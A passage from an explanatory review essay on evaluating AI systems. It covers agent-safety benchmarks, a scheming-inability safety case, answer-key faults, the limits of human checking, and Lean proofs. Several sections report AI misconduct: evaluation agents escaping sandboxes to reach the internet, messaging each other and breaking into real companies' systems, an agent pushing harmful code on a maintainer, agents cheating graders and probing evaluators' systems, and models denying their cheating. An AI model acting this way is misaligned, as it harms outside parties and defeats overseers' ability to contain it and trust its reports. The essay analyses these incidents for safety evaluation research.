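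None of this tests whether agents refrain from harmful actions. The ReAct harness gave the model a calculator, a text search within the prompt and a scratchpad, but the model used none of them in about three quarters of the runs. Gringras's results are therefore compatible with those of Yu and colleagues, since giving a model power over money may change its behaviour a lot even if putting it in a loop changes its answers very little.

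Gringras also used Opus 4.6 to build most of the test software, which might have favoured that model. Without Opus, the map-reduce loss is 5.6 points instead of 7.3.

### What a questionnaire leaves out

Many safety tests describe a situation and ask the model what it would do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* that these answers are a poor basis for predicting how an agent would behave.

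In one of their examples, an AI learns that its developer will replace it the next day. A model answering a questionnaire is told this, told that it could secretly copy itself, and asked whether it would. An agent working at the company would have to find the same fact in a cheerful email about a software upgrade, among a fire safety policy and chat messages about lunch. Nobody would tell it that the email matters or offer it a choice between copying itself and doing nothing.

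Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young identify four differences between the two situations. The agent's input is longer and messier, and the agent often has to infer the important facts. Its output can be any sequence of actions its tools permit, and each action may look harmless on its own. It sees the results of its actions and adapts to them. Finally, the harness changes how the model processes information, for example by prompting it to plan or giving it a memory.

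Compacting an agent's memory helps it through long tasks but can also make it less safe. Li, Fung and colleagues warn in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) that when a harness summarizes old text, the summary may omit an instruction such as "confirm before acting". The agent then continues without the restriction.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite studies in which models usually refused harmful requests in conversation but often carried them out as agents, without any jailbreak. Li and colleagues report that GPT-4o with tools completed 48% to 55% of harmful tasks on the AgentHarm benchmark. GPT-4o is an old model, so these figures are weak evidence of current refusal rates.

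Other parts of the case are weaker. Several of the cited studies show that tools or planning make a model more capable, but this doesn't show that agents are less safe than models. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call their evidence preliminary and the question open. A questionnaire can also be useful without reproducing real situations. Psychologists can use one to measure extraversion if the answers correlate with how people behave. To test for such a correlation in AI, a study would compare many models' answers with the actions of agents built on them, much as *PACE* did for ability scores.

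Even tests of agents don't produce one general measure of safety. Li and colleagues ran twelve models on four agent-safety benchmarks and compared the rankings using Kendall's W, a statistic that equals 1 when all the rankings agree. They got 0.10, while four random rankings would give about 0.25 on average. Four benchmarks are too few to rule out moderate agreement. The benchmarks also tested different risks, including harmful requests from users and malicious instructions hidden in documents, and a model can handle one well and the other badly.

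### Does a safety case for a model cover the system?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind published one for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which argues that the model is unable to cause severe harm by scheming, meaning that it secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. The argument has two steps:

1. To cause severe harm this way, an AI would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation.
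2. Tests indicate that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of the two.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) spent about four person-months examining DeepMind's safety case for *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. They could not tell whether "AI model" meant only the language model or also its harness, long-term memory, tools and guardrails. The case applies to "internal deployment" but doesn't specify which teams would use the model or for what. Google has about 185,000 employees and runs Search, Android and Chrome, so internal deployment could cover anything from a few research experiments to work on software that billions of people use.

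This ambiguity affects the second step because, if the tests covered a model without long-term memory, they may not show what the same model could do after weeks of accumulated notes. Barrett and colleagues judged that the tests moderately supported the claim that Gemini lacked top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it would lack such stealth in deployment. They reached the same judgements about situational awareness. They also point out that DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test.

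They challenge the first step with two accidents. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, bad code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders into the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. Neither disaster required stealth, only access to an important system and a failure of the usual checks. These cases weaken the premise that severe harm requires stealth. But nobody involved was trying to cause damage, so the cases are weaker evidence of how easily an AI could cause damage on purpose without being caught.

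The review judged the case by the standards for a deployment decision, but Barrett and colleagues had only limited contact with DeepMind and did not know whether it had used the case to make one. If the case was a research exercise, the missing description of the system is a smaller fault. The reviewers also praise DeepMind for publishing its argument and tests, without which outsiders could not have found these problems.

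### What happened when test agents reached real systems

In 2026, three organisations reported that agents in hacking evaluations had acted against real people or companies. The evaluations measured whether agents could solve hacking problems, not whether they would stay within the limits of the task.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes evaluations run in July in sandboxes, isolated computers that were supposed to have no internet access. The sandboxes could reach an internal service for installing software, which could reach the internet. Agents exploited previously unknown flaws in the service to get online and exchange messages with one another without permission. Some of them then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly to look for solutions to their tasks. An unreleased research model drove most of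 the activity, and some agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

Many of the tasks may have been impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. Most of the agents had already obtained the required answer by cheating but thought the grader would also check how they had found it. The grader did not check this, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

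OpenAI had tested the sandbox beforehand, but the tests did not reveal the flaws the agents used. Its monitoring of models' reasoning covered many training runs and most internal coding work, but not these evaluations. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warnings. One team had noticed unauthorised messages and internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant this was. The evaluations resumed after repairs.

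Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). According to Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher, about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used an unauthorised channel.

Both the model and its environment contributed to the failure. OpenAI found that a training run that contributed to the research model had rewarded increasingly complex cheating. The agents also kept working on tasks that seemed impossible and adopted goals from one another. Their environment gave them a way out and lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's products. Even so, some agents read the messages, recognised the activity as wrong and declined to join in.

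After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes three cases in which a Claude model got into an outside organisation's real systems. *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests* (Tarre, 2026) reports that these cases involved six of the 141,006 runs Anthropic reviewed. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a third-party test environment was misconfigured and had it.

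The surroundings were therefore the main cause, because the instructions gave the models reason to treat a real company's computers as part of the exercise. But the model mattered too. *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the three models involved (Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal prototype) behaved differently once there was evidence that the targets were real.

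Six runs in 141,006 isn't the rate at which models break into real systems when they can, because many of the runs may never have had a working connection. The first count was also incomplete. In a later assessment, Anthropic explained that its search had missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. Those transcripts included a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Opus 4.6.

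Scientific American reports that AISI had deliberately enabled internet access in its evaluation, so the agents did not have to escape from anything to get online. In 122 runs with seven models in late July, AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, spread over 10 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol, with its safeguards against hacking misuse disabled, took the other two.

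In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to persuade the maintainer of a public software project to accept harmful code. The maintainer rejected it, and AISI found no evidence of harm to anyone. According to AISI's technical paper, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, it is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people.

This failure, too, came from both the set-up and the agents. AISI put real people within the agents' reach, and the agents took actions that nobody had asked for. The counts differ between models, which suggests that some are more likely to do this than others, but the counts aren't rates, since AISI may not have run every model equally often.

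### How much depends on the model?

Developers can reply that these incidents are weak evidence about their products, because evaluators told the models to hack and removed safeguards that customers' versions have. OpenAI has evidence for this. After the incident, it built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure during the same kind of hacking tasks. It found that production ChatGPT's harness and system prompt (standing instructions) can reduce this tendency more than 100-fold. It also estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.

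If the hundredfold reduction is right, testing a model without its production harness can greatly exaggerate the product's danger. But OpenAI measured the reduction after the fact, and its use of the word "can" suggests a best case. Even a large reduction may leave some risk when there are many agents. If 10% of agents would compromise infrastructure without the harness and 0.1% would with it, a group of 1,200 would still contain about one such agent on average. In July, agents shared what they discovered, so one such agent could have helped the others.

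The reply also supports the view that safety depends on the whole system, because the protection came from the harness and prompt, which OpenAI's own evaluation left out. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young note that customers can put a model into harnesses that its developer neither built nor controls. A low rate in ChatGPT is therefore weak evidence of how the same model will behave in someone else's agent.

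Safety also depends on which model is used. In the simulated bank, Llama and Mistral had the same rules, prompts and payment tool. On plain requests, Llama attempted or completed a forbidden transfer in 63% of runs and Mistral in none, although Mistral still broke the rules on most of the ambiguous requests.

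## When can people no longer tell whether an answer is right?

Every score so far has depended on a grader that could tell right answers from wrong ones. Doubts about whether people can keep doing this usually refer to one of five problems:

- The answer key is wrong.
- The output is too long for anyone to check.
- Experts can read the output but cannot judge it.
- The output persuades the person rating it, whether or not it is correct.
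- No person has done the task, so there is no human result to compare it with.

Only some of these problems mean that people can no longer tell whether an answer is right. A careful person can often find and correct a wrong answer key, for instance.

### Wrong answer keys

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the benchmark of 500 real software bugs. OpenAI picked the 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs, and at least six software engineers reviewed each one. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that the task description did not mention. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features, and the remaining 5.1% had other faults. The tests for one task import a function called "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere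 in the description, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails.

OpenAI found faults in 59.4% of the tasks it audited, but that rate does not apply to the whole benchmark, because it audited only tasks that a strong model often failed, where faults are most likely. The 82 faulty tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark's 500. If all the other tasks are sound, a system that solved only those would score about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%.

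OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, then audited that benchmark too and withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. A review assisted by AI agents counted 200 broken tasks, and a review by engineers counted 249. Both covered only the 286 tasks that an automated filter had flagged, so they would have missed any faults in the rest. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reports a separate audit of the full set that found 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable. That figure should be lower than OpenAI's, because OpenAI also counts tasks whose tests let incomplete fixes pass.

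These faults may partly explain why SWE-Bench Pro scores levelled off at large token budgets in the study by McFadyen and colleagues, since extra tokens do little to help an agent that has to guess a name.

Mathematics has the same problem. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports errors in 42% of the benchmark's problems, which expert mathematicians had written and vetted. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338. It corrected or removed 19 of the 50 Tier 4 problems. Google's AI co-mathematician scored 48% on 48 Tier 4 problems, but the corrected set has only 43, so that score was probably affected. AI helped find the errors. In May, a notice in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* said that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems and that a thorough human review would follow.

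### How a faulty key can reward the worse system

Suppose a test has 100 questions and its answer key is wrong on 10 of them. A system that answers every question correctly scores 90, while one that repeats the key's errors and gets the rest right scores 100.

More generally, let e be the share of questions with a wrong key, a the system's accuracy on the other questions, and m the chance that it gives the key's wrong answer on a faulty one. Then

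score = (1 − e) × a + e × m

Suppose the answer key is wrong on 10% of the questions (e = 10%). A system that matches the key on 95% of the questions where the key is right (a = 95%) and on 60% of those where it is wrong (m = 60%) scores 91.5%. It ranks above a perfect system, which scores 90%, although it is right on at most 89.5% of the questions.

A system may match a wrong answer key because it saw the key in training or because it makes the same mistakes as the experts who wrote it. There is some evidence of training exposure on SWE-bench Verified, where GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. Those tasks are worth 6.2 points on the full benchmark. On one of them, the model's reasoning showed that it had memorized a parameter from the software's release notes. The tests required this parameter, but the task description did not explicitly ask for it.

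Errors in an answer key matter less when systems' scores are far apart. If 10% of the key is wrong, the errors can reverse the order of two systems only if their accuracy on the sound questions differs by less than about 11 points. The leading systems on an old benchmark are usually closer than that. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro, 80.3%, is higher than the roughly 70% of tasks that OpenAI considers sound. Memorised fixes could explain some of the excess, and lax tests could explain some of it too.

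### Outputs too long to read

AI agents ported Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, in 11 days. The port is 535,496 lines long. Someone reviewing 400 lines an hour would need about 1,340 hours to read it, or about eight months of full-time work.

A competent programmer could probably understand most of those lines but lacks the time to read them all. Ten reviewers could do it in under a month. A port should also behave like the original, so people can check it without reading the code, by running both programs on the same inputs and comparing the results.

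Many long texts cannot be checked quickly. Huyen gives the example of a book summary in *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us*. Anyone can reject gibberish, but to check a coherent summary you might have to read the book, which takes longer than writing the summary did.

Reading a sample of a long output helps only with common errors. If a reviewer reads a random 5% of an output with 100 scattered errors, the chance of seeing at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or more than 99%. If the output contains a single fatal error, the chance of seeing it is 5%. The reviewer can therefore estimate how common errors are but cannot say that the work is safe to use.

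### Proofs that experts struggle to judge

In *First Proof* (February 2026), Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues published ten questions from their own mathematical research. They had answers to all ten but kept them encrypted for a short time. OpenAI posted attempts at all ten, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said six had a high chance of being correct. After expert feedback, OpenAI believed at least five were likely correct, according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* (2026). Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences reports that the organisers found some of the submitted solutions nearly impossible to vet.

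This could mean that the proofs were too hard for the experts to check, or that nobody had arranged for enough experts to read them. The first batch had no funding or formal grading, only a message board. The second batch, in June, is better evidence because the organisers recruited about 30 specialists. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that four AI systems produced 39 proofs of up to 12 pages, and that at least two referees judged each proof without knowing which system had written it.

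A proof passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. If it was unclear whether a revision was minor, it counted as minor when the referee was confident that a mathematician in the field could make it without anyone having to check the result. The organisers reached a verdict on every proof. Seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution, and the best system got six or seven basically right, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*.

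Specialists could still judge these proofs, but doing so took expertise. The AI solutions often covered the routine steps in great detail and rushed through the hardest one. Some stated that a key claim followed from standard arguments, or cited a paper that did not contain the claim. A referee who didn't know the literature could easily miss these problems.

The verdict can also depend on the grading standard. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) contains two grading policies. Under the olympiad policy, a proof has a substantial error if it omits a nontrivial argument that the result needs. Under the expert policy, the same omission is minor if the proof states the claim and gives a coherent route to it, and nobody has shown that the route fails. Experts can disagree even under a single standard. For first-batch solutions, *RMA* (2026) recorded a verdict only when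 all assigned experts agreed, and otherwise called the result inconclusive.

In October, the organisers released the results of a third batch. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved seven of the ten problems and ProofCouncil, a harness from an academic team, solved nine. Scores ran from −1 to 1, and declining to answer scored zero, so a bad enough proof scored lower than no proof. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) notes that this design counts the burden of reading an incorrect proof. Systems that submit long, plausible but wrong proofs take up the time of the few people able to check them.

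### When doctors cannot improve the answer

OpenAI asked physicians to write answers to the health conversations in HealthBench, a benchmark it introduced in May 2025. Some of the physicians saw answers from several models and tried to write a better one. They improved on answers from OpenAI's September 2024 models, but on average they could not improve on answers from its April 2025 models.

This is weaker evidence than it may seem that physicians can no longer judge answers. The test measured whether they could write a higher-scoring answer, not whether they could notice a dangerous one. Physicians also wrote the scoring criteria, which a model then applied. The comparison therefore relied on physicians' ability to say what a good answer should contain, even though those who took part did not raise the average score. Both generations of models are now old, and a similar test with current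 ones would be more informative.

### Answers that persuade the rater

A rater may also accept an answer because it is convincing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments by AISI, the University of Oxford and others. People in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with an AI or a human without being told which, and rated it again. The AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points further than 56 elite debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and researched them in advance. In another experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Professional canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence, and the AI raised it by about 21 pence.

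The AI's advantage seems to come from making more claims. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 when the researchers limited it to human speed and message length. Under those limits, it was no more persuasive than debaters who had practised against it. The number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness across the groups, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%.

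The most worrying result for grading is that people hardly noticed false claims. The share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate correlated at only 0.05 with people's sense that the partner had lied or made things up. An automated pipeline checked the claims by searching the web, so its mistakes could have weakened the correlation.

The study's participants were ordinary people discussing policy, and nobody had asked them to grade anything. A mathematician refereeing a proof has more knowledge, more time and a reason to look for errors. The study is good evidence about casual users and public ratings, but it does not show that AI systems can persuade expert graders to accept wrong answers.

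The effect on opinions also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed again five to ten months later. This fading would not help much with grading, because a rater usually judges an answer straight away.

### Tasks that no person has done

Time horizons depend on how long tasks take people. METR's January 2026 task set included 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only five of them. The other 26 times are estimates.

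This makes the score harder to interpret, but people can still grade the answers. In MirrorCode, a test suite can check the rebuilt program even though no engineer has done the same work without AI. Epoch AI estimates that the bioinformatics toolkit would take 2 to 17 weeks, which is more than an eightfold range, or about three doublings. If horizons double every 4.7 months, as AISI once estimated for hacking tasks, this range corresponds to more than a year of progress.

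A poor baseline can also mislead. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) discusses a Microsoft-affiliated study in which an AI system correctly diagnosed 80–85.5% of 304 difficult published cases, while 21 physicians averaged 20%. The physicians were generalists and were not allowed to use search engines or consult colleagues, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well a hospital would have handled the same patients. Researchers can build fairer baselines if they pay for them. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited champion debaters, paid them to prepare and offered them bonuses.

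### Manheim's chess argument

Manheim argues in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability* that AI systems could become far better than the best humans without anyone being able to measure it. Suppose that in 1970 you had started tracking the progress of chess programs by asking grandmasters to grade their moves. For decades, the grades would have matched the programs' real strength. By the late 1990s, they would have become unreliable, because the moves that grandmasters preferred were not always the ones that won, and a program would have lost marks for finding a better move than the grandmaster.

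This is the same problem as the faulty answer key, but the error is harder to fix. Engineers can find a bad test by reading it carefully, but if the best players in the world all misjudge a position, consulting more players won't correct the key.

People can still tell which of two chess programs is better, even when both outplay every human, because the programs can play each other and the rules determine who wins. According to Manheim, this is how we know that chess programs took about a decade after Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion in 1997, to become far better than the best humans. Huyen points out that it is easier to judge the result of a game than the strength of one move.

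The argument is strongest where expert opinion is the only standard and the experts are often wrong. Having systems compete doesn't help much if people vote on the winner, as they do in Chatbot Arena, because the more persuasive system may win. The argument is weakest where people can check results without relying on opinion. Manheim accepts that people can check mathematics and count car accidents, although speed limits would keep them from seeing that a self-driving car could drive safely at much higher speeds.

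His medical examples are somewhere in between. If an AI finds a cancer on a scan that no doctor can see, a benchmark labelled by doctors counts it as a false alarm. The patient may develop a visible tumour a year later, but somebody has to go back and check the AI's answer against it. For treatments, Manheim thinks doctors would reject the AI's better suggestions and never find out they were better. That seems too strong, because a randomised trial could compare the AI's choices with the doctors'. But doctors would have to let some patients receive treatment they believed was wrong, and an ethics board might well refuse to approve that.

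### Checking is often easier than producing

People can often check work that they could not have done themselves, or not as quickly. One problem in First Proof's second batch had taken two mathematicians four to five months. The referees wrote an average of 2.6 reports on each of the 39 proofs, and did most of this work at a two-day meeting. They had an advantage over referees of open problems because the organisers already had a proof for every problem.

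In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether experts can judge research that has no answer key. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Each agent used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for calls to the model and additional money for experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers then reviewed the results.

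The two reviewers gave the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6, and rated their own confidence at 4 and 5 out of 5. One objected that an agent had concluded that no useful signal existed after trying a few without success. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar failures. Both reviewers also complained about the writing, which one called "dense and heavily hedged". This made the papers harder to assess, but the reviewers still rejected them.

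The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approaches. But one of the agent's own tools, a model that saw only the finished paper, raised many of the same objections and never recommended acceptance. Kirgis and colleagues point out that this doesn't prove the model is a good judge, because both papers were bad and it may reject everything. Likewise, the human experts showed that they could reject weak work, but not that they would recognise a paper better than their own.

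Peer review is already unreliable for papers near the acceptance threshold. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees independently review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review had been repeated. This problem predates AI-written papers, but a large number of them could make it worse.

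Rejecting a proof is easier than accepting one, because a single fatal error is enough to reject it, while accepting it requires confidence that there are none. If a referee has an 80% chance of noticing each fatal error, independently of the others, a proof with one such error gets past the referee 1 time in 5, and a proof with five gets past about 1 time in 3,000 (0.2⁵). As AI systems improve, their wrong proofs will probably contain fewer errors, so referees may accept a larger share of the wrong proofs even if their own skill has not changed.

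### Which outputs are affected?

The evidence does not show that people have lost the ability to judge short proofs, code with good tests or clearly flawed research papers. Specialists can still do it if somebody finds and pays them. Formal proofs, audited answer keys and models that act as judges could take over some of that work.

People can no longer tell whether a long report or summary is right when checking it would take as much work as writing it and they can't test it by running it, as they could a program. They also can't tell whether advice is right when it goes against what experts believe and its results arrive years later or never. A hospital could test an unusual treatment in a trial, but a government usually can't run the same decade twice to compare two economic policies.

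No one yet knows whether people can tell if research is right when it is as good as the best human work or better. Experts can recognise a correct answer even when it is novel. In First Proof's second batch, one system solved a problem about random processes with a different approach from the authors' own, and the referees recognised the proof as correct and were impressed. But that proof was at most 12 pages long, and they could check every step. An empirical paper also depends on choices of data and method, which can't be checked the way a proof can.

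When this happens also depends on who is checking. A specialist may spot a false citation in a proof that a student would accept. Most people who use AI systems are not specialists in what they ask about, so they have trouble judging answers to much easier questions.

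## What can check an answer when people cannot?

Half of the solutions a checker accepts can be wrong, even if it accepts 95% of right solutions and only 5% of wrong ones. Suppose an AI system claims to have solved 1,000 open problems, and 50 of its solutions are right. On average, the checker accepts 47.5 of the 50 right solutions and 47.5 of the 950 wrong ones.

Let π be the share of claims that are right, t the share of right claims that the checker accepts, and f the share of wrong claims that it accepts. Then

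share of accepted claims that are right = πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

When right claims are rare, f matters far more than t. In this example, raising t to 100% only lifts the share of accepted claims that are right from 50% to 51%, while cutting f to 0.1% lifts it to 98%. The same checker would do well on routine work where 90% of the claims were right, because more than 99% of those it accepted would be right.

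A second checker with the same error rates would raise the share from 50% to 95%, but only if its mistakes are independent of the first checker's. If both accept the same wrong claims, the second removes none of them. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) similarly warn in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that automatic feedback becomes more vulnerable to shared errors and exploitation as it relies less on independent evidence.

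### Proofs that a computer can check

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. Somebody writes the claim in Lean, using definitions from its library or new ones. A person or an AI model then writes the proof as code. A small program called the kernel rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow from the axioms, the definitions or theorems that already have proofs. Nobody has to trust the author or read the proof, so f is close to zero for the claim as written in Lean.

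A Lean file can look finished even when its proof has a gap. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (noze, 2026) points to two ways this happens. An author can write "sorry" in place of a missing step, or add an axiom that assumes the hard part. Both are easy to find because Lean can list every assumption a proof depends on.

A mismatch between the formal statement and the question is harder to notice. In Lean, 3 − 5 equals 0 if both are natural numbers, so a formula copied from a textbook may change its meaning. A statement can also be true only because it applies to nothing. "Every even prime above 2 is a perfect square" has a valid proof because there are no such primes. The kernel would accept the proof, and only a reader who knew the original question would object. That reader has to check the statement and its definitions, which is usually far less work than checking the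 proof but takes similar expertise.

In September 2026, OpenAI released a paper and a Lean proof that it claimed solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that the company's model took about 88 hours to find the solution and that formalizing and checking it took another 17. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof does not match the paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The result may well be right, but the Lean check does not verify the argument in the paper, which is the one mathematicians have been trying to follow.

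Lean does not check whether a result is new or important either. Scientific American describes a formalized result from GPT-6 Astra that turned out to be less original than it first appeared, because its key step combined ideas from two papers published in 2016 and 2019.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems, as described in Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). An unreleased model produced them. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and that an average result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computation.

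About 42% of the main results in OpenAI's mathematics papers came with a Lean formalization, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* cites a company representative's slightly different estimate that OpenAI released about half of the results without full verification. This was a change from August, when OpenAI published ten results, all with Lean proofs, and took responsibility for their correctness in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*.

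Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts because of a single sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that the company also revised 14 others, with changes that ranged from repaired proofs to an outdated citation. These 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the total, but they include only the problems OpenAI found in the first days, so the true error rate could be much higher. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that he expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but that some of the proofs without a Lean check will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

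Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. Those failures would help readers judge how often the model's claimed proofs are right. The 372 published problems are about 9% of the 4,000 that the model attempted. If the model reported failure on the rest, its claimed proofs may be mostly right. If it produced a plausible proof for nearly every problem, the reliability of the published proofs depends heavily on how OpenAI picked them. A developer can misjudge which proofs are right. OpenAI first thought that six of its First Proof attempts were probably right, but at least one was wrong, as Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports.

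Outside experts have struggled to read the collection. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in number theory, his field. He found seven relevant, and only one had a formal check. That is far below the 42% for the whole collection, so formalization may be uneven across fields, though 30 papers is a small sample. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and couldn't understand it. A Lean proof would show whether the theorem is true, but it probably wouldn't help him understand why.

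Later in October, OpenAI said that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, a framework used in particle physics, is mathematically sound. The proof is 1,147 pages long, so a physicist reading ten pages a day would need almost four months to read it carefully once. OpenAI has withheld it while a committee of five physicists decides what to do. They want to be convinced that the proof is correct before releasing it.

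### Running the work

Most outputs have no formal proof, but people can test a program by running it on an input and comparing the result with the correct one. If a program passes tests on 1,000 randomly chosen inputs, its failure rate is probably below 0.3%, because a program with a higher rate would have had a more than 95% chance of failing at least once (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 5%).

That bound covers only inputs like the ones in the test. A payroll program might pass all 1,000 tests and still fail on every employee who changes jobs on 29 February. The tests can also be faulty, as many were in SWE-Bench Pro.

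An experiment can check a scientific claim. It can show that a prediction was right even if nobody understands how the AI arrived at it, but it may take months and does not show that the explanation is right. An agent can also run too few experiments to support its conclusion, as did one of the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested.

### When agents pass without doing the task

An agent that can act on its surroundings may also satisfy the grader without doing the work. It might write a program that returns the expected answers to the known tests, look up a published solution, or try to get the answer from the evaluation software. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) reports how often this happens in AISI's hacking tests. AISI counted an action as cheating if it was a shortcut to the goal that was outside the task's scope or against its rules.

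All five models tried to cheat in some of their runs without being prompted to. AISI detected cheating attempts in 14.1% of GPT-5.4's runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026) reports 475 runs per model, so that would be about 67 runs. Many of the detected attempts may have failed. AISI used a model to review the trajectories, and it treats the rates as lower bounds because that model misses some cases. More capable models did not consistently try to cheat more or less often than weaker ones, so AISI suspects that the details of training matter more than ability.

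One task was impossible to solve because AISI had set it up wrongly. The agent kept trying, and eventually wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage.

Asking an agent afterwards whether it cheated is unreliable. Models did not always admit to cheating attempts, and they described the attempts as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either, and in some runs a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway. AISI reviews transcripts by hand before publishing capability results, and to the best of its knowledge no undetected cheating has inflated those results.

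Even a low rate of successful cheating can badly distort a score on hard tasks. If an agent solves 5% of tasks honestly and cheats its way past the grader on another 5%, half of its passes are false, as in the example of the 1,000 claims.

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol produced time horizons of 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated runs in which the agent cheated. Counting cheating as failure gives the lowest figure, and counting it as success gives the highest, which is at least 24 times as long. The lowest figure may be too low, since an agent that cheated might also have been able to do the task properly. But none of the three measures how long a task a customer could give the agent and expect it to complete honestly.

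### Looking for contradictions

Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr proposed finding errors without an answer key by looking for answers that contradict each other. Suppose an AI forecaster gives a 30% chance that an earthquake will destroy a certain bridge by 2030 and a 20% chance that one will do so by 2035. At least one forecast must be wrong, because a bridge destroyed by 2030 also counts as destroyed by 2035. People can see this without waiting until 2035, and the method works no matter how much better the forecaster is than people.

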